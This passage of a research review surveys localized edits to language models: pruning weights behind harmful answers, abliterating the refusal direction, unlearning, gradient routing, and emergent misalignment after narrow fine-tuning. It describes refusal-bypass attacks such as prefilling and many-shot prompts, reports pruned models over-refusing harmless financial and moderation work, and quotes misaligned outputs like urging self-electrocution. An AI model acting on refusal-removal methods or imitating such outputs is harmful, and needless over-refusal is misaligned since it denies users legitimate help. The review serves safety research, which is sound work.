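The correlation between score and drop in performance was 0.95 in Llama, 0.73 in Qwen and 0.95 in Mistral. But each correlation was computed from only four groups, and with four points even a correlation of 0.95 barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correlations were higher, between 0.94 and 1.00, when performance was measured only on MMLU, but the scores had also been computed from MMLU questions.

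The forecasts were less reliable when Cai and colleagues recomputed the scores with 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions. In Llama, the lowest-conflict quarter of heads became the worst one to train. Although the conflict scores were now based on math problems, the model scored only 63.4% on GSM8K after that quarter was trained, compared with 83.4% for the third quarter. The researchers suggest that other heads can compensate when one is masked during a long calculation, so masking heads one at a time makes important ones look dispensable.

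Using fewer MMLU questions also changed the results for Qwen. With 500 questions, the model's average ability score was 54.8 after training the highest-conflict quarter of heads. With 100, it was 73.9, less than a point below the score for the lowest-conflict quarter, and the model resisted more harmful prompts. Cai and colleagues describe the method as robust with 100 examples because the lowest-conflict group still came first, but the conflict scores would have misled a developer using them to identify dangerous heads.

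Ranking heads by gradient conflict alone might work about as well as using the combined score. When Cai and colleagues did this and trained the quarter with the least conflict, average ability was within a point of the combined score's result in all three models. The simpler ranking would avoid the slow step of masking every head. At roughly a minute per head, scoring all 1,024 heads in Llama takes most of a day on one high-end processor.

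Neither study tested much beyond the behaviours it started with. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their fix on common sense and sentiment classification, and Cai and colleagues tested knowledge and mathematics. Neither measured sycophancy, bias or political views, which might also shift when researchers steer against hallucination. The lack of over-refusal tests is a more obvious omission, because both methods aim to preserve or strengthen refusal, and Mahmoud and colleagues warn that safety training can suppress accurate answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Cai and colleagues trained on 2,500 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, but their safety tests used only harmful prompts.

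## Deleting weights or directions linked to harmful behaviour

Deletion is the bluntest localized intervention because the model gets no further training to help it adjust to the loss. In several models, deleting a tiny fraction of the weights greatly reduced the ability to write harmful answers, and the effect extended from one kind of harm to others. The deletions also made the models refuse harmless requests or apologize before answering. In another study, models became more optimistic about share prices after their refusal direction was deleted, although they had never refused to predict prices before.

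### How the weights are chosen

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, pruned models, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They started from the loss L on a harmful answer, which is −log P(answer | request) and is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. Each weight w gets a score:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

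To a first approximation, setting w to zero changes the loss by minus this score. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, its score is −0.1, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. The weights with the most negative scores are the candidates for deletion.

Orgad and colleagues averaged each weight's score over 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, with answers from a version of the same model that no longer refused. They then scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign this time because any strong effect on ordinary answers is worth protecting. They deleted only weights that ranked high for the harmful requests but not for the ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions work like the retain set in unlearning.

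The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% of the total, or some 40,000 in a model with eight billion, but they were not all in one place. Orgad and colleagues also tried deleting only the chosen weights in one continuous half of the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deleting those in the best half worked as well as the full deletion, but in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no half did.

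Scores for choosing weights also worked much better when computed on plain text than on text with the usual chat markers, perhaps because the markers led the method to select weights that process chat formatting.

The results depended heavily on which weights were deleted. As a control, deleting random weights, matched to the chosen ones in size and in number within each part of the model, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones did reduce harmfulness, but by less, and in Llama it damaged instruction-following more. These results are clearer than those for retraining attention heads, where retraining random heads had much of the same effect. But random deletion is a weak control, because most single weights in a large model have almost no effect.

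### Effects on other kinds of harm

The tests used a separate set of harmful requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers with specific, usable content. The original models refuse most of these requests, so the researchers also used attacks that bypass refusal, such as starting the model's answer for it. Under that attack, pruning lowered the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

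To see whether the effect spread to other kinds of harm, Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to delete using one kind and tested the model on another. They removed examples that belonged to both. For instance, when testing on privacy, they left requests for malware that steals personal data out of the malware examples. Harmful answers of the other kinds also fell substantially, whichever kind they used to choose the weights. The sets of weights for two kinds of harm overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia questions.

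A drop in hate speech after pruning for malware is a welcome side effect. Developers can't list every harmful request in advance, so an intervention is more useful if it also reduces harms outside its examples. The benefit extended to requests translated into nine languages, including Thai, Swahili and Bengali, where the pruned models scored lower than the originals in every case. This is somewhat reassuring, given Zhao and colleagues' finding that safety neurons mostly differ between languages.

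Pruning did not stop every attack. When the prompt contained 16 examples of harmful exchanges, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, slightly higher than the original's 0.218. The pruned Qwen models never scored above 0.044, regardless of the number of examples. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples also restored part of the lost ability. Many of the restored answers were structured like harmful answers but lacked usable detail, which suggests that the models kept the underlying knowledge but their ability to express it was damaged.

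*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes removing parameters linked to unsafe behaviour. The method needs no gradients, and the paper reports that the models remained useful.

### Which models can be pruned cheaply

How much pruning could reduce harmfulness without damaging other abilities depended heavily on how developers had trained the model. Orgad and colleagues measured the reduction they could achieve without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. In their strongest test, which suppressed refusal and supplied the start of the answer, pruning within that limit cut the harm score by 82% in Llama and by more than 90% in the two Qwen models, but by only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training.

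Llama and Mistral differ in many other ways, so a better comparison is between training stages of the same model. OLMo-3-7B is trained first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same limit on lost accuracy, deleting weights could reduce harmfulness by 38.5% after the first stage and by 83.1% after the second. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training gradually concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights, though they say a controlled experiment is needed to confirm the cause.

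Model size also mattered. Among Qwen models, pruning couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so at 7 billion only with a significant loss of general ability, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion. Developers could therefore use a new model's size and training history to roughly predict how much pruning would damage it, which most of the localized interventions described so far don't allow.

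The same procedure failed for factual knowledge. When the researchers deleted weights that mattered for trivia, harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. Even if pruning for harm has a small side effect, pruning for something else may have a large one.

### Damage to harmless uses

The appendix to the pruning study lists several losses that the headline results do not show. All figures in the table are percentages.

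| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68 | 64 | 69 | 65 |
| Accuracy on six reasoning and reading tests | 63 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
| Harmful requests recognized as harmful | 99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless requests mistaken for harmful | 2 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Refusals to explain why a request is harmful | 50 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
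| Refusals to say whether a request is harmful | 2 | 18 | 0 | 91 |
| Refusals of harmless financial questions | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

General accuracy fell by four or five points. Orgad and colleagues call this drop minimal, but they chose how many weights to delete partly to keep trivia accuracy high, so the trivia scores are a favourable measure.

The changes in refusal are much larger. Qwen almost never refused to explain why a request was harmful before pruning, but almost always refused afterwards. If a company used the pruned model to moderate content, it would refuse most of the work. Orgad and colleagues argue that the models still understand harm, because they could usually judge and explain requests when someone started the answer for them. This finding helps explain how the abilities are organized, but users don't normally start a model's answers.

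Even with that help, the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama misclassified nearly a third of harmless requests as harmful, and its average accuracy across harmful and harmless requests fell from 98.5% to 84%. Qwen's fell from 99.5% to 89%. The paper describes detection as largely preserved, which is true compared with the steep drop in harmful answers but understates the loss for anyone who needs an accurate filter.

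The test on financial questions is unusual because the researchers were looking for a side effect they expected. Models learn to refuse some requests about money, such as strategies for insider trading, so the weights behind harmful answers might also be used for ordinary financial advice. All three pruned models did become more cautious, but in different ways. Llama declined 70% of the questions, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen began 73% of its replies with an apology and then usually answered. The researchers were right about where the side effect would appear and in which direction, but a bank could not have used their prediction to determine whether its assistant would still answer questions.

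None of the six reasoning and reading tests would have revealed this, just as the benchmarks used for SN-Tune and NeST could miss over-refusal.

### Pruning against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning a model beforehand would prevent it. They used three sets of 6,000 examples of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each set, they trained a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the remaining 1,000 prompts. They used those answers to choose which weights to delete from the original model, then trained the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

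Afterwards, they asked each model eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, clearly misaligned and unrelated to the subject of the training. Risky financial tips therefore didn't count if the model had been trained to give them. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, for example, an unpruned Qwen suggested making quick money by selling counterfeit goods with fake reviews, while the pruned version suggested buying things cheaply and reselling them.

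Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the weights were chosen using data on the same subject as the later training. In most combinations, it worked about as well when the subjects differed. For example, deleting weights chosen with bad medical advice also reduced misalignment in a model later trained on bad financial advice. Deleting random weights had no such effect.

Pruned models still learned to give the bad advice. They scored almost the same as unpruned models on a ten-point scale for how strongly answers showed the trained behaviour, even on the prompts that had guided the pruning. Pruning therefore limited how far the misbehaviour spread but did not prevent it in the subject where it started, so a medical assistant trained on bad advice would remain dangerous to patients.

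Two results count against the idea that a single mechanism produces all harm. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers, the intervention described earlier, reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less, although the reduction in hate speech from malware pruning might have suggested it would help here too. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, deleting weights chosen with advice about extreme sports significantly reduced coding ability. Orgad and colleagues suggest that their settings may have caused this drop, but a developer working with advice about extreme sports would have had no obvious reason to check the model's code.

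### Optimism after the removal of refusal

Orgad and colleagues also made versions of their models that no longer refused. Removing refusal left Qwen's trivia accuracy between 64% and 69%, but reduced the share of harmful requests that it recognized as harmful from 99% to 63% in one version and 18% in another. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it answered that the phrase was ambiguous. The ability that was damaged, recognizing harm, is at least closely related to refusal, which the edit was meant to remove.

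Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in predicting share prices, a task that involves nothing to refuse. Abliteration is an existing edit that removes a model's refusal direction. Fafuła compared Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with abliterated versions of each. Each model played the research director of a fund and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the coming weeks. It had to state its confidence, list the risks and write one sentence arguing against its own decision.

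The questions covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each question, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The original model and its edited version read the same reports and debate transcripts, and no model refused to answer. Weekly share prices are nearly impossible to predict, so a consistent difference between two models is more likely to reflect their tendencies than their skill.

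The table shows the edited version minus the original. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the sentence against its own decision (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |

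Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals. The mostly rising market during the 18 weeks can't explain the gap, because the original models were tested on the same weeks. Even in weeks when the market fell, the gap was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

After the edit, average stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Gemma's fall was less than 0.01, which hardly matters by itself, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen's rise was more than 13 times as large as Gemma's fall, so measuring the edit in one model would not have predicted the direction or size of the change in the other.

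Editing also changed how far ahead Qwen predicted. Each model could make its prediction for one, two or four weeks ahead. The original Qwen chose one week about 95% of the time, and the edited version did so about 55% of the time. Both versions of Gemma chose one week almost every time.

Instruction-following hardly changed. Every decision came in the required format. Both versions of Qwen always listed an acceptable number of risks and named a concrete event or price that would change the decision. Gemma named one slightly less often after editing, down from 95% to 85%. A developer who checked only instruction-following would have found no difference between the edited Qwen and the original.

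Fafuła did not run general benchmarks, which would probably also have missed this kind of shift. A change in disposition, meaning how a model leans when the evidence is inconclusive, shows up mainly on questions with no correct answer. Scoring the share predictions for accuracy wouldn't have revealed the shift either, because no version had any real skill at making them.

Fafuła rejects the explanation that the edited models were speaking more freely, because the originals hadn't refused anything and greater freedom should have raised confidence in both models. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since a model can be cautious without refusing, as the pruned Qwen's apologetic answers to financial questions show. Removing refusal might also remove some of that caution, which would still be a side effect but would have a more ordinary cause.

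### Limits of the stock study

The same developer made both edited models and hasn't published the exact method. The experiment did not include an equally large edit along a random direction for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the refusal direction. It also used only one task, in Polish, with the model in a single role. Fafuła notes that the edited models may have become more positive in general rather than more optimistic about shares, and that only tests outside finance could distinguish the two.

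Only the rise in optimism confirms a prediction that Fafuła had registered before the main experiment. A second prediction was that the edited models would less often report a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but all four models did this so rarely that the experiment could hardly test it. The third was that the edited models would use fewer words of doubt. Both did, but Fafuła settled the list of words only after seeing data, so this result is exploratory. The opposite changes in confidence and the models' longer self-criticism are also exploratory. A second experiment should test these exploratory results before anyone relies on them.

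### Software faults that looked like side effects

Fafuła's pilot results were wrong because of a flaw unrelated to refusal. Different tools had compressed the original and edited models, storing each weight with fewer bits in slightly different ways. The edited model's low-confidence answers disappeared in the pilot, but when the models were uncompressed, the edited Gemma gave more of these answers than the original. Across five attempts at the same question, the models' predictions disagreed 45% of the time in the pilot, compared with 5–9% for the uncompressed models.

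The main study had a second fault. Every chat model comes with a template, a small file that turns the instructions and the user's message into the text the model reads. The edited Gemma's template was outdated and wrapped the instructions in brackets and added stray characters. Fafuła discarded all 5,400 of the edited model's decisions and collected them again with the original model's template. For large companies, the rise in optimism was greater in the new run, so the fault had partly hidden this side effect.

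An ordinary comparison would miss both faults, since the models ran normally and gave sensible answers. Fafuła found the template fault by counting the tokens each model received for the same question, because the counts should have matched. Token counts can't reveal a difference in compression, so he also compared the weight files and settings of each pair and ran all four models exactly as their developers had published them, on identical software.

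## Unlearning narrow knowledge or behaviour

Unlearning trains the model further instead of deleting the knowledge or behaviour. Its side effects are worst for things the model processes similarly to the target, such as facts worded like the forgotten one or refusals in a related domain. Confining the knowledge to chosen weights during the original training has reduced this damage most clearly, but the evidence comes from small models and almost all of it concerns knowledge rather than safety behaviours.

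### The forget loss and the retain loss

*From Domains to Instances* (2026) gives the usual objective as a sum of two terms, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = forget loss + retain loss

The simplest forget loss is the prediction error on the forget set with its sign reversed, and the retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction error on the retain set. In principle, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but training on that much text again is impractical, so researchers use a sample.

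Researchers often test the model on the same kind of text they used in training to preserve its other abilities, so their choice of text largely determines which side effects they find. If unlearning damages abilities that this text doesn't cover, the training does nothing to prevent the damage and the test doesn't reveal it.

Many researchers therefore add "neighbours" of the forget set, which are examples they expect unlearning to affect. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes three kinds, using the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi as the person to forget. Direct neighbours are people or things closely connected with him, and indirect neighbours are similar people, such as other Italian historians of the period. Syntactic neighbours share only the wording of a question, as "When was Donald Trump born?" does with "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" Chang and Lee introduced syntactic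 neighbours in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* and found that unlearning harms them most, though a retain set chosen by subject would leave them out.

The choice of retain set can also have a modest effect. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced the neighbouring facts in the retain set with general Wikipedia text, the average score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one unlearning method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

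### Why forgetting Paris affects Madrid

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) show that unlearning one fact can also damage others with similar wording. They computed the weight update that would make Llama-3.2-1B forget "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.84, so Sondej and Yang describe the second fact as being unlearned 84% as strongly as the first.

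A small step that unlearns Paris raises the model's error on Madrid 84% as much as an equally long step aimed at Madrid would. This figure compares the effects of the two updates and does not measure how much less often the model recalls Madrid.

The Paris update overlapped less with the same fact in other languages: 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. It therefore targeted an English sentence pattern more than a fact about France. Its overlap with facts of a different form, such as what salt contains, was about 10% or less.

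The overlap follows from how training computes an update. For one token and one weight matrix, the update is the product of the activation a entering the matrix and the gradient g coming back from the loss. The similarity of two updates is then

cos(update 1, update 2) = cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂)

Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across different facts, and that gradients were somewhat less similar. Most of what the model represents just before the answer is general, such as that the answer should be a capital city.

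If overlapping gradients spread the damage, researchers should also be able to use gradients to choose what to protect. *GRACE* (2026) selects the retain set this way and reports better unlearning than with earlier selection methods.

### Removing the shared directions

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes the general part of the activations and gradients before computing the update. It treats whatever is common across the forget texts as irrelevant to any one fact, and works as follows:

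1. Run the forget texts through the model and store the activations and gradients at each MLP being trained.
2. Compute the average activation, scaled to length one (m), and the directions in which the activations vary most, known as principal components (pᵢ).
3. Project these out of each activation: a′ = a − (a·m)m, then a″ = a′ − Σ(a′·pᵢ)pᵢ.
4. Do the same for the gradients.
5. Multiply the filtered activations by the filtered gradients to get the weight update.
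6. Recompute the shared directions after each pass through the data, because they drift as the model changes.

Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. In a made-up example, the activation for a sentence about Paris is (3, 1, 0) and the activation for one about Madrid is (3, 0, 1), where the first number stands for everything the sentences share. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. Removing the first number leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of zero, so an update built from one no longer affects the other.

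This projection resembles ablating a refusal direction, but it changes only the training update. The shared directions stay in the model, which still uses them for other facts.

In the main test, Sondej and Yang made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn hazardous facts about biology and cybersecurity. They then tried to bring the facts back by fine-tuning the model on other facts from the same category. They compared CIR with two other methods, Gradient Difference and Circuit Breakers. Gradient Difference uses the two-term loss above, and Circuit Breakers pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original values.

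After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best earlier method's on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are high partly because the earlier methods ended up with almost no reduction.

CIR also had a much smaller effect on ordinary text. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when prediction error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. The earlier methods lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point within that limit, so the researchers allowed them a 3% rise. The reported 30-fold difference in disruption is the ratio of these two limits.

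Side effects also predicted whether the forgetting would last. Across 50 runs, forgetting that happened before the error on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived the fine-tuning attack, but the attack could usually undo forgetting that happened later. Sondej and Yang suggest that methods with large side effects mostly break general representations, which an attacker's training data can repair.

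WikiText is a weak test of the original problem, because a model could lose many harmless facts worded like the forgotten ones while its average error on encyclopedia articles barely changed. A cruder filter, tried on the Paris example, gives more direct evidence. It removed whole rows and columns of the update, which cut the effect on Madrid from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

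CIR may also not work for behaviours. Sondej and Yang point out that a tendency such as deceptiveness may rely on representations that are common across many texts. CIR removes common representations from the update, so it would then remove the intended target too.

### Unlearning refusal in one domain

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) made Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn refusing requests in a single domain, to see whether the models would still refuse requests in other domains. They tested this with two domains, cybersecurity and a broader category they call safety.

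Unlearning refusal for cybersecurity had fairly limited side effects. In Mistral, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% for cybersecurity requests and from 94% to 64% for safety requests, while the rates in the other five domains changed by about six points or less. In Qwen, the rate fell from 93% to 10% for cybersecurity but only from 98% to 91% for safety. The largest change in Qwen's other domains was a ten-point fall for sensitive content.

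The effects of unlearning refusal in the safety domain spread much further. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. "Repaired" models had extra training on refusals from the affected domains.

| Domain | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Mistral, repaired | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (intended) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
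| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |

In Mistral, refusal fell as much for cybersecurity and bias as for safety. This may be partly because the "safety" examples came from several general collections of harmful requests, which made the target broad. In Qwen, the safety run also trained far more weights than the cybersecurity run, so the comparison between the two domains is fairer in Mistral.

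MMLU scores reflected almost none of this, falling by about one point in Mistral and 0.2 points in Qwen. However, Mushtaq and colleagues had used MMLU questions to decide when to stop training, which partly ensured a good score. In one welcome side effect, Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests that sound unsafe fell from 51.5% to 10.5%.

Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, although they measured only refusal, not the wider misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad examples. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning towards compliance spread in much the same way.

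The repair used a retain set one to three times as large as the forget set, containing refusals from the other domains and some harmless examples. The researchers conclude that the repair can largely restore refusal, but the results for unlearning are more mixed. Mistral regained all the refusals it had lost for cybersecurity but only about 30% for bias. Qwen regained about half for cybersecurity, a fifth for bias and none for privacy. Adding the same kind of data to ordinary fine-tuning worked better and brought Mistral's refusal rate for bias back to 96%.

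Every domain in the test was also in the retain set, so the repaired scores don't show what happened to refusal in domains outside that set.

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing how the original models represented the domains. They took 200 prompts from each domain, recorded the layer 5 activations at the last token, and used principal components to find a direction for each domain, which they called a concept vector. Then they measured the cosine similarity between one domain's vector and the activations for prompts from the other domains.

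In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped broadly with every domain. This matches the overall pattern of side effects, but it covers only two interventions, and the researchers already knew the results when they looked for the overlap. Mistral's refusal of toxic requests is an exception, since it fell by only 3.5 points after safety unlearning despite the broad overlap.

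### Locating the knowledge first

Another way to limit side effects is to find the parts of the model that hold the knowledge and train only those. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that success depends on how those parts are found. Causal tracing tends to select parts that strongly affect the answer, but these may only retrieve a fact that the model stores elsewhere. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the model's representation of the fact's subject. For athletes, these were the layers where a probe became much more accurate at identifying the athlete's sport.

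Researchers trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give false answers, using one loss term for the new answers, one for other facts and one for general text. They then retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of their lost accuracy when the edits had targeted the layers that look up facts, and up to 63% when the researchers had used causal tracing to choose which parts to edit.

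Edits to the lookup layers affected neighbouring facts only slightly less than other edits did. Finding the right mechanism therefore did more to make the edit last than to protect other knowledge.

Other studies suggest that current methods may not find the right weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters, much as Hase and colleagues had found for editing. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing methods mostly suppress the use of the weight vectors that encode a concept and barely change the vectors themselves.

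These studies had no way to establish for certain which weights held the knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training personal details of invented people into known weights. It divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details changed only that group's own 5% of the weights, scattered at random. Three groups became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

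Each unlearning method's score was the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups would stand out more than one from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model, the best existing method scored 0.515. AlphaEdit, the fact editor that protects sampled knowledge, could not separate the two sets of people, and stronger settings made the model forget both almost equally.

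Boglioni and colleagues then ran a simple version of Gradient Difference that could change only the correct weights. It scored 0.915, removed the target information about as well as the best existing method, and did less damage to general ability. The email addresses were also harder to recover than with the other methods.

This result shows what perfect localization could achieve, but the conditions were favourable because the experiment had placed the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be retained in separate weights. In an ordinary model, they may not be separated this way.

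### Confining knowledge during training

Gradient routing creates that separation during the original training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) mask gradients to control which data can change which parts of a network. In its simplest form, the mask depends on the training example, so text about viruses, for instance, might change only a few reserved neurons. Developers can later delete those neurons to remove the knowledge.

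The labels can be incomplete. Once the reserved part has learned something useful about viruses, it also helps to predict unlabelled text about them, so the rest of the network has less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Deleting the part of a model reserved for specific knowledge can still do a lot of damage to its other abilities. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology and 1.94 on general web text. After 32 steps of training on general text, and an attempt to restore virology with two examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on general web text. The deletion therefore affected mainly virology only after the rest of the model had adjusted through further training.

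A later version trains the model to work without the reserved part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles could change only these reserved parts, which were switched off for a tenth of the other articles.

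After deletion, the model was slightly worse on general topics, as if it had received about 5% less training. It needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. After RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the text it is meant to forget, relearning took 50 steps.

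Shilov and colleagues used no unlearning and only left biology articles out of the training data, but the model still became worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Better localization can't remove this side effect, because knowledge of biology helps a model perform well on those subjects.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data, and the model's general ability stayed close to that of a normally trained model.

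When half the training data had no labels, confining knowledge to removable modules worked better than filtering, which missed the unlabelled examples. Roland and colleagues measured how much ordinary training would give the same prediction error on the removed subjects. It took 60% of a full run to match the model with removable modules and 85% to match the model trained on filtered data.

LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as the modules when all the data was labelled, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the knowledge out of the shared weights, whichever method developers use. The modules were easier to combine, since using several adapters together made the model worse.

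### Planned locality against later unlearning

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tests planned locality most directly. Wybitul and colleagues trained six versions of the Wikipedia model, using Shilov and colleagues' method for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. The more steps used this method, the more distinct the model's representations of biology became from those of other subjects. They then applied the same three ordinary unlearning methods to every version, without deleting the reserved parts or using the location of the biology knowledge.

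Under two of the three methods, including RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the normally trained model did for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third, the normally trained model lost only 1.3 times as much as they did, a difference within the margin of error. RMU's side effects were tiny in every version, so its fourfold improvement matters little in practice.

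The retain set contained no medicine, chemistry or environmental science, and unlearning generally damaged the model's knowledge of these subjects more than its knowledge of others. Separation cut that damage to about a quarter under one method, but made no clear difference under RMU.

This supports planning ahead, and it also suggests that side effects can be roughly predicted. Wybitul and colleagues could measure how separate the subjects were before unlearning began, and side effects were generally smaller in models with more separation. The prediction was coarse because the six models fell into two clusters. The special training may also have changed other things besides the separation.

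Planning ahead also means deciding, before training a model, what to remove. That is feasible for virology, where developers can label articles by subject, but harder for sycophancy or deception, which can appear in text about anything. Cloud and colleagues confined behaviours only in a simple grid game, where they trained separate modules to reach two kinds of square. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation in their language models would survive later training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

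## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Updating a tiny part of the model can be enough to cause it, so restricting which weights change does not by itself prevent broad changes in behaviour.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the training data as 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that has a security flaw. The answers don't mention the flaws. A control model learned to answer with safe code.

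The trained models then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 4.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

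The 20% figure probably overstates the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing that the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test on 12 open models, training each one twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described confronting the person with a gun. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested became misaligned, but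 many of the test sentences were also about harm and safety, so they were closer in subject to the training data.

### Smaller updates can spread further

At rank one, the smallest possible, a LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + baᵀ

where a and b are vectors. For an input x, the output changes by b(a·x). If W has 5,000 rows and 25,000 columns, training adjusts 30,000 numbers instead of 125 million. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single adapter of this kind, in one layer, can produce emergent misalignment. The formula shows why its size offers little protection: the adapter acts on any input with a component along a, whatever the subject.

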